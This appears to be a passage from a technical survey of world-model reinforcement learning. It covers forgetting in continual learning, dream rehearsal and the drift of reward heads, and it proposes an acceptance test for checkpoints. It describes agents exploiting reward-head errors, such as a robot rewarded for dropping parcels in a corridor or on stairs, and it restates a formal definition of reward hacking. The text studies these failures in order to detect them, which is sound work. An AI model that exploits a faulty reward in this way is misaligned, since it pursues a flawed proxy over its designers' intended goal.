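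### What Dreamer agents forget between tasks

An agent that learns tasks one after another goes through a large retraining each time the task changes. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) studied which past experience a world model should replay in this situation. Its best design, Continual-Dreamer, doesn't require task labels. It outperformed earlier methods that also work without them on two families of small grid and dungeon games.

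Later designs differ mainly in what they replay. The agent in *Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with A Life-Long World Model* (2023) generates old experience with copies of its earlier world model and policy and a separate generative model. This avoids storing the original images, but mistakes in the copies can enter the new training data. *ARROW* (2026) gives Dreamer a replay buffer that preserves a broader mix of old experience in the same amount of memory. This helped substantially when the tasks had little in common, but only slightly when they shared structure. When the agent went through the series of tasks twice, it forgot essentially nothing between its two encounters with a task, whereas ordinary Dreamer did forget.

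Those results describe the agent's behaviour but do not show where in the agent the loss occurs. Nijjer notes that this line of work assumes that protecting the world model will protect the policy, and that nobody had tested this. In the four-task experiments described earlier, replaying all past data kept returns at about 0.96, 0.94 and 0.8 on three tasks, but the policy for the other deteriorated.

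The strongest evidence about the encoder and dynamics comes from the recovery experiment described earlier, in which the whole world model stayed frozen. Imitating imagined rollouts raised the actor's real return on the forgotten task from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85. The actor had no new contact with the environment, so the encoder, dynamics and reward head must together have retained enough information for it to relearn the task. Reinforcement learning on the same model was erratic. One run reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, and another collapsed to 0 and also ruined performance on a different task. With full replay, the loss was therefore mainly in the policy head. Without replay, Nijjer found that new training completely overwrote the old representation, so the loss extended to the encoder.

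Keeping a frozen actor for each task partly worked. When the agent always chose the right actor, all five runs passed on every task, but the frozen actor for the hardest task averaged only 0.62. The world model appears to have kept training with replay in those runs. If so, replay can keep an encoder stable enough for a frozen head to work, whereas the frozen actor failed almost completely without replay.

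Nijjer obtained better results with dream rehearsal, which refits the actor continually. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the agent imagines rollouts from stored states of each earlier task, scores them, and trains the actor to imitate the highest-scoring quarter. It makes 50 such updates per earlier task. With four tasks, this adds about 15% to the computation. All three runs with four tasks passed, and so did all three with eight. Training the actor to imitate successful recorded episodes instead was simpler and also passed, but the return on the hardest task averaged 0.68, compared with 0.82 for dream rehearsal.

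The scoring of imagined rollouts turned out to be the difficult part. A first version continued to add predicted value after an imagined episode had ended, where the latent states resembled nothing in training. In a task with deadly lava, 10% to 38% of the rollouts that the actor imitated had walked into it. The revised score first computes the reward that the rollout actually reaches,

realized = Σₜ γᵗpₜrₜ,

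where pₜ is the predicted probability that the episode is still running at step t. It then ranks rollouts by

10 · [realized > 0.3] + realized + γᴴp_H V(s_H).

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose one rollout reaches the goal for a realized reward of 0.90, and another runs for 15 steps without reaching it and ends in a state that the critic values at 0.95. With γ = 0.997 and no bonus, the second rollout scores 0.91 and ranks above the successful one. The bonus raises the successful rollout's score to 10.90, which puts it first.

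This evidence comes from small gridworlds, with three runs per main experiment. The method also depends heavily on the reward head. If that head assigns a bonus for releasing a parcel anywhere, it will also assign the bonus to rollouts in which the robot drops parcels in the corridor, and the actor will learn to imitate them.

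## Checking that the reward head still measures the intended reward

Every agent that plans with predicted rewards, or learns a policy from them, depends on its reward head as much as dream rehearsal does. If the head overestimates the reward of some situation, the actor or planner will favor actions that lead to that situation.

The agent's own statistics can hide this. In the gripper example, dropping a parcel on the spot scores 10, while the best real plan at the fork scores 8.1. A chart of predicted returns would therefore show an improvement even though the robot delivered nothing.

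### Random and systematic reward errors

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse reward errors for REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Hafner and colleagues also use to train Dreamer's actor. Random errors that average zero leave the expected gradient unchanged, and more rollouts reduce the noise they add. A systematic error b(s, a) changes the expected gradient from ∇J to

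∇J + ∇B, where B = E[Σₜ γᵗ b(sₜ, aₜ)].

A stale reward head, one not updated since the latent space was retrained, makes systematic errors because it gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same latent state. The policy then learns to maximize the predicted reward, including the error, and extra rollouts only make the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise.

A reward error b that is the same everywhere is harmless if all episodes are equally long, because B then doesn't depend on the policy and ∇B is zero. But if a delivery ends the episode, a constant error of 0.05 per step can make never finishing worth more than delivering, just as it did for staying in one corner of the building. A check therefore has to cover the level of the head's outputs as well as their order.

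### Reward heads without continuing labels

As long as the environment supplies rewards, new data corrects the reward head in the situations the agent visits. Other reward heads get no new labels, for example because people rated a set of recordings only once or because the labels come from an earlier task. If the encoder then trains only on images or latent predictions, none of its losses keeps the reward head accurate.

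*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed dataset. Its reward head first trains on the rewards in that dataset. In the last phase, the transformer that supplies the heads' features stays frozen, and only the policy and value heads learn, using predicted rewards. Hafner and colleagues note that training the whole transformer in this phase helps slightly, but that the reward, dynamics and policy-prior losses must then continue "to preserve their functions". They give this as a design rule and do not measure how quickly the reward head would fail without it. The rule does show that the head can keep training after labelling ends, if the labelled observations have been kept.

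*Dream to Remember* (2026) freezes both parts. For each robot task, a small classifier learns from demonstrations to recognize success, with states after completion as positive examples and a sample of the other states as negative ones. It then supplies a reward of 1 or 0 at each imagined step. Freezing both parts prevents drift, but the negative examples come from demonstrations, which probably contain few of the failures that a policy in training can produce. *Dream to Remember* uses no reward model with its second world model, because that world model was not accurate enough for policy optimization.

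### Reward errors on imagined states

Imagined states have no reward labels, even if the environment rewards every real step, because the agent never took the imagined actions. A partial workaround is to have the world model predict ahead from a recorded state using the recorded actions, and to use the rewards that actually followed as labels.

*Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward head this way in an agent based on DreamerV3. The model predicted 15 steps ahead without further images, and a stop-gradient let the additional loss update only the reward head. The table shows how this loss alone affected the return in three navigation tasks.

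| Task | Runs per version | Return without the loss | Change with the loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Maze, 9 × 9 | 12 | 19.12 | +0.57 | −1.55 to 2.70 |
| Memory Maze, 13 × 13 | 6 | 23.37 | −4.39 | −8.16 to −0.61 |
| MiniWorld, 9 × 9 | 12 | 18.09 | +2.74 | 1.16 to 4.33 |

Labels on imagined states thus did not reliably improve behaviour, perhaps partly because the reward head lacked information. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the head anticipated the reward for reaching a target, using an index that is not a probability. In the smaller maze, the index was 0.482 for visible targets but only 0.154 for targets that the agent had seen earlier but no longer could. When the head also received an explicit, continually updated memory of the target's position, the index rose to 0.679 for visible targets and 0.587 for those out of sight. In all three tasks, the version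 with both the memory input and the additional loss had a higher return than the version with neither.

Labels along recorded actions still don't cover actions the agent never took or steps after the episode ends. In Nijjer's gridworlds, real episodes lasted about ten steps and 99.7% of imagined rollouts ended within the 15-step horizon, so the first scoring rule for dream rehearsal almost always included predictions from after the end.

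*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes how to compare predicted and actual rewards while a trained DreamerV3 agent is operating. At each step, the agent predicts the next 16 rewards and, once the real ones arrive, averages the absolute differences. However, the actor chooses the imagined actions from predicted states, so the robot's real actions may differ. A large difference in rewards can then come from the actions or the dynamics instead of the reward head. Repeating the prediction with the recorded actions removes the difference in actions, and running the reward head on the encoded real states removes both causes.

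The published results depend on the situations tested. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated balancing task, over three seeds with ten episodes each. It suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step kept errors small. In the lunar lander that Smolyanskiy and Shock studied, however, the reward head missed most of the penalty for an imagined crash. These findings are compatible because a trained policy's average return contains little information about rare disasters.

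An imagined state may not even have a correct reward. In an example from *TransDreamer* (2022), an older version of Dreamer imagined a ball in a colour that did not exist in its environment, so no label exists for checking the reward head's output there.

One can look for such states by estimating how well experience supports each prediction. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entropy of the prediction, a common measure of uncertainty, gave no warning of any of 20 falls in a control task, while the paper's own measure gave a warning before all 20. This measure assigns each imagined transition a trust between 0 and 1 and multiplies these values along the rollout, so 16 steps with a trust of 0.95 leave a trust of 0.44. An agent can reduce the weight of later rewards as trust falls. But trust applies to the transition, not the reward, so if the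 robot has released hundreds of parcels, the model can predict a release with full trust while the reward head assigns it the wrong reward.

### An acceptance test for each new checkpoint

A new encoder, its dynamics model and its reward head can be tested together before the agent plans or trains a policy with them. The test needs a set of labelled situations that training never uses:

1. Include ordinary, rare and harmful situations, labelled by people who know the intended reward. Harmful ones can come from a simulator, accident records or staged scenes, such as an empty box on the stairs.
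2. Add pairs in which the intended reward and a correlated feature disagree. For the gripper example, the robot pushes a parcel onto the right desk with its gripper closed, and then releases one in the corridor. For the charger example, a fully charged robot stands far from the goal, and a nearly empty one stands beside it.
3. Run the reward head on each situation twice, once on the encoded state and once on the state that the dynamics model predicts from a few steps earlier with the recorded actions.
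4. Compare the outputs with the labels, with the outputs of the last accepted checkpoint and with those of the first one.

Suppose that leaving a parcel on the stairs should bring a reward of −10, and that the test set contains 100 situations.

| Situation | Number | Intended reward | Last accepted checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Parcel on the right desk | 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
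| Parcel left on the stairs | 1 | −10 | −9 | 2 |

The new checkpoint has a lower average absolute error (0.24, down from 0.35), but its predicted reward for the harmful case, leaving the parcel on the stairs, has changed from negative to positive. With a discount of 0.9, a planner would now score this above delivering the parcel to a desk more than 15 steps away.

Mean squared error would reveal the fault here, since it rises from 0.13 to 1.46. But in a set of 10,000 situations with the same mix of ordinary cases and one parcel on the stairs, the same fault would go undetected because the error would fall from 0.12 to 0.03.

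A ranking error is a pair of situations in which the reward head doesn't give the higher output to the one with the higher intended reward. The new checkpoint makes 79 such errors among the 1,679 pairs with different intended rewards, or 4.7%, which would pass a 5% threshold. But among the 99 pairs that include the stairs, the rate is 80%. Setting a separate threshold for each group is therefore safer, as is rejecting any checkpoint that ranks a harmful outcome above doing nothing.

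Even a perfect result on a few harmful situations is weak evidence. If a checkpoint ranks 30 independently chosen harmful situations correctly, its true failure rate on such situations could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 situations, that upper bound falls to about 1%.

The worst case deserves this attention because a policy can seek it out. Timor and colleagues bound the difference between predicted and true return by

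ε/(1 − γ)

plus a term for dynamics errors, where ε is the largest reward error over all states and actions. In the example, the largest error in the test set rises from 1 to 12 while the average falls. The bound held in all 525 of their numerical tests but was typically about 65 times too large, so it is a poor estimate of the actual damage.

Rankings should also compare outcomes the agent could choose between at a single decision. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) examined a value head that judged states for a robot policy. After fine-tuning, the value head separated states that led to success from the rest with an AU-ROC of 0.87 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when it ranked the policy's candidate actions at a single decision, the correlation with their outcomes was at most 0.05 in absolute value. A reward head might have the same weakness, and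 a test that only mixed easy and difficult situations would miss it.

No finite test covers every policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π),

where J is the expected return under the given reward. If the policies include all small variations of some policy, two rewards that each distinguish between policies can avoid such a reversal only by ranking all of them identically. On a finite list of policies, the requirement is weaker. It is therefore sensible to state which comparisons a checkpoint has passed, and to include some between whole policies. Five saved policies, each run for real, give ten pairs in which to compare predicted and actual returns.

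The list of situations has to grow as the agent's policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds an updated policy's rollouts back into its world model because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. A fixed list of test situations can miss those states too. An easy way to find new cases is to run both checkpoints on unlabelled observations and have people label those on which the outputs differ most. In the example, the output for the stairs changes by 11 and no other output changes by more than 0.3. This search can't find mistakes that both checkpoints share, so the labelled cases are still necessary.

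A rejected reward head can be refitted and tested again. If any test situations go into the refit, new ones have to replace them.

### A frozen reward network on a changing encoder

Chu's is still the most direct comparison of a frozen and a changing encoder under one reward network, with output variances of 0.002 and 0.087. It uses a language model rather than a world-model agent, but the design is close to the problem considered here. A two-layer network receives LLaMA-3-8B's encodings of a prompt and a response, and the difference between them. Chu trained this network on 64 auxiliary tasks to help score preferred responses above rejected ones, then froze it. During the main training, its output was multiplied by 0.3 and added as a bonus to an ordinary reward model's score.

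If the reported variance refers to the output before this multiplication, changes in the encoder shifted the total reward by a standard deviation of about 0.09. The ordinary reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 on held-out responses, so the comparisons reversed by this drift would mostly be between responses with similar scores.

Changing the encoder still seems to have cut the bonus's benefit by more than half. Compared with the same training method without the bonus, the win rate rose by 6.5 percentage points with the frozen encoder but only 2.8 with the changing one. The ordinary reward model probably limited the damage, and an agent whose only reward comes from a stale head would lack that protection.

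It is unclear how much of the variance came from changing inputs. Chu also does not report how often the drifted network scored a rejected response above a preferred one, and an acceptance test would need that figure.

### Whether continued reward labels are enough

Even an agent that keeps receiving rewards may need much of this checking, because an acceptance test is for rare cases. Nijjer's reward head did keep working while the latent states drifted, and rewards can be easy to learn. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward model's error by 89% but the dynamics model's error by only 22%. But these figures are averages on held-out data, so they do not cover the rare cases.

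Other agents had faulty reward heads even though the heads kept receiving reward labels. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) reports that DreamerV3's reward head failed to predict most of the sparse rewards in Crafter, a small survival game. In a simulated earthmoving task, the head did not predict the reward for successful dumping, and the policy often dropped rocks outside the truck. In a series of robot tasks, the agent got stuck after the first task.

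Lee and colleagues suspect that the average loss encourages these omissions. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 4 and the head predicts it at step 5, the squared errors total 2, whereas predicting 0 throughout gives a total of only 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because if steps 4 and 5 are equally likely, predicting 0.5 at both gives a total of only 0.5, which is better than omitting the reward. Their remedy spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps, which trains the head towards similarly spread predictions.

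Smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of 19 achievements in Crafter, but two of its three versions lowered the agent's score. Lee and colleagues suspect that smoothing led the head to predict rewards where there were none. An acceptance test should therefore count falsely predicted rewards separately from missed ones. Training more often on sequences with rare rewards also helped in the robot tasks, though less than smoothing, while a larger reward head made almost no difference. These faults arise while the reward head is still being trained with supervision, and they can occur without encoder drift.

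Continuing to train the reward head on labels keeps it measuring the intended reward only if several conditions hold. The labels have to express that reward, because a sensor that registers the gripper opening would train the head to reward dropped parcels. Recent batches have to include situations like those the policy reaches in reality and in imagination, and the head has to learn faster than the encoder changes. The agent's mistakes also have to lead to experience that corrects them. This usually happens when the head overestimates a reward, because the agent tries to collect it and records the true value, but it may not happen after an underestimate, because the agent avoids the situations that would correct it.

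When these conditions hold and mistakes do little harm, running the acceptance test occasionally should be enough. If a mistake can hurt someone, each new checkpoint needs the test even while the robot is still receiving rewards, because it should not have to make the mistake to get a reward label for it.
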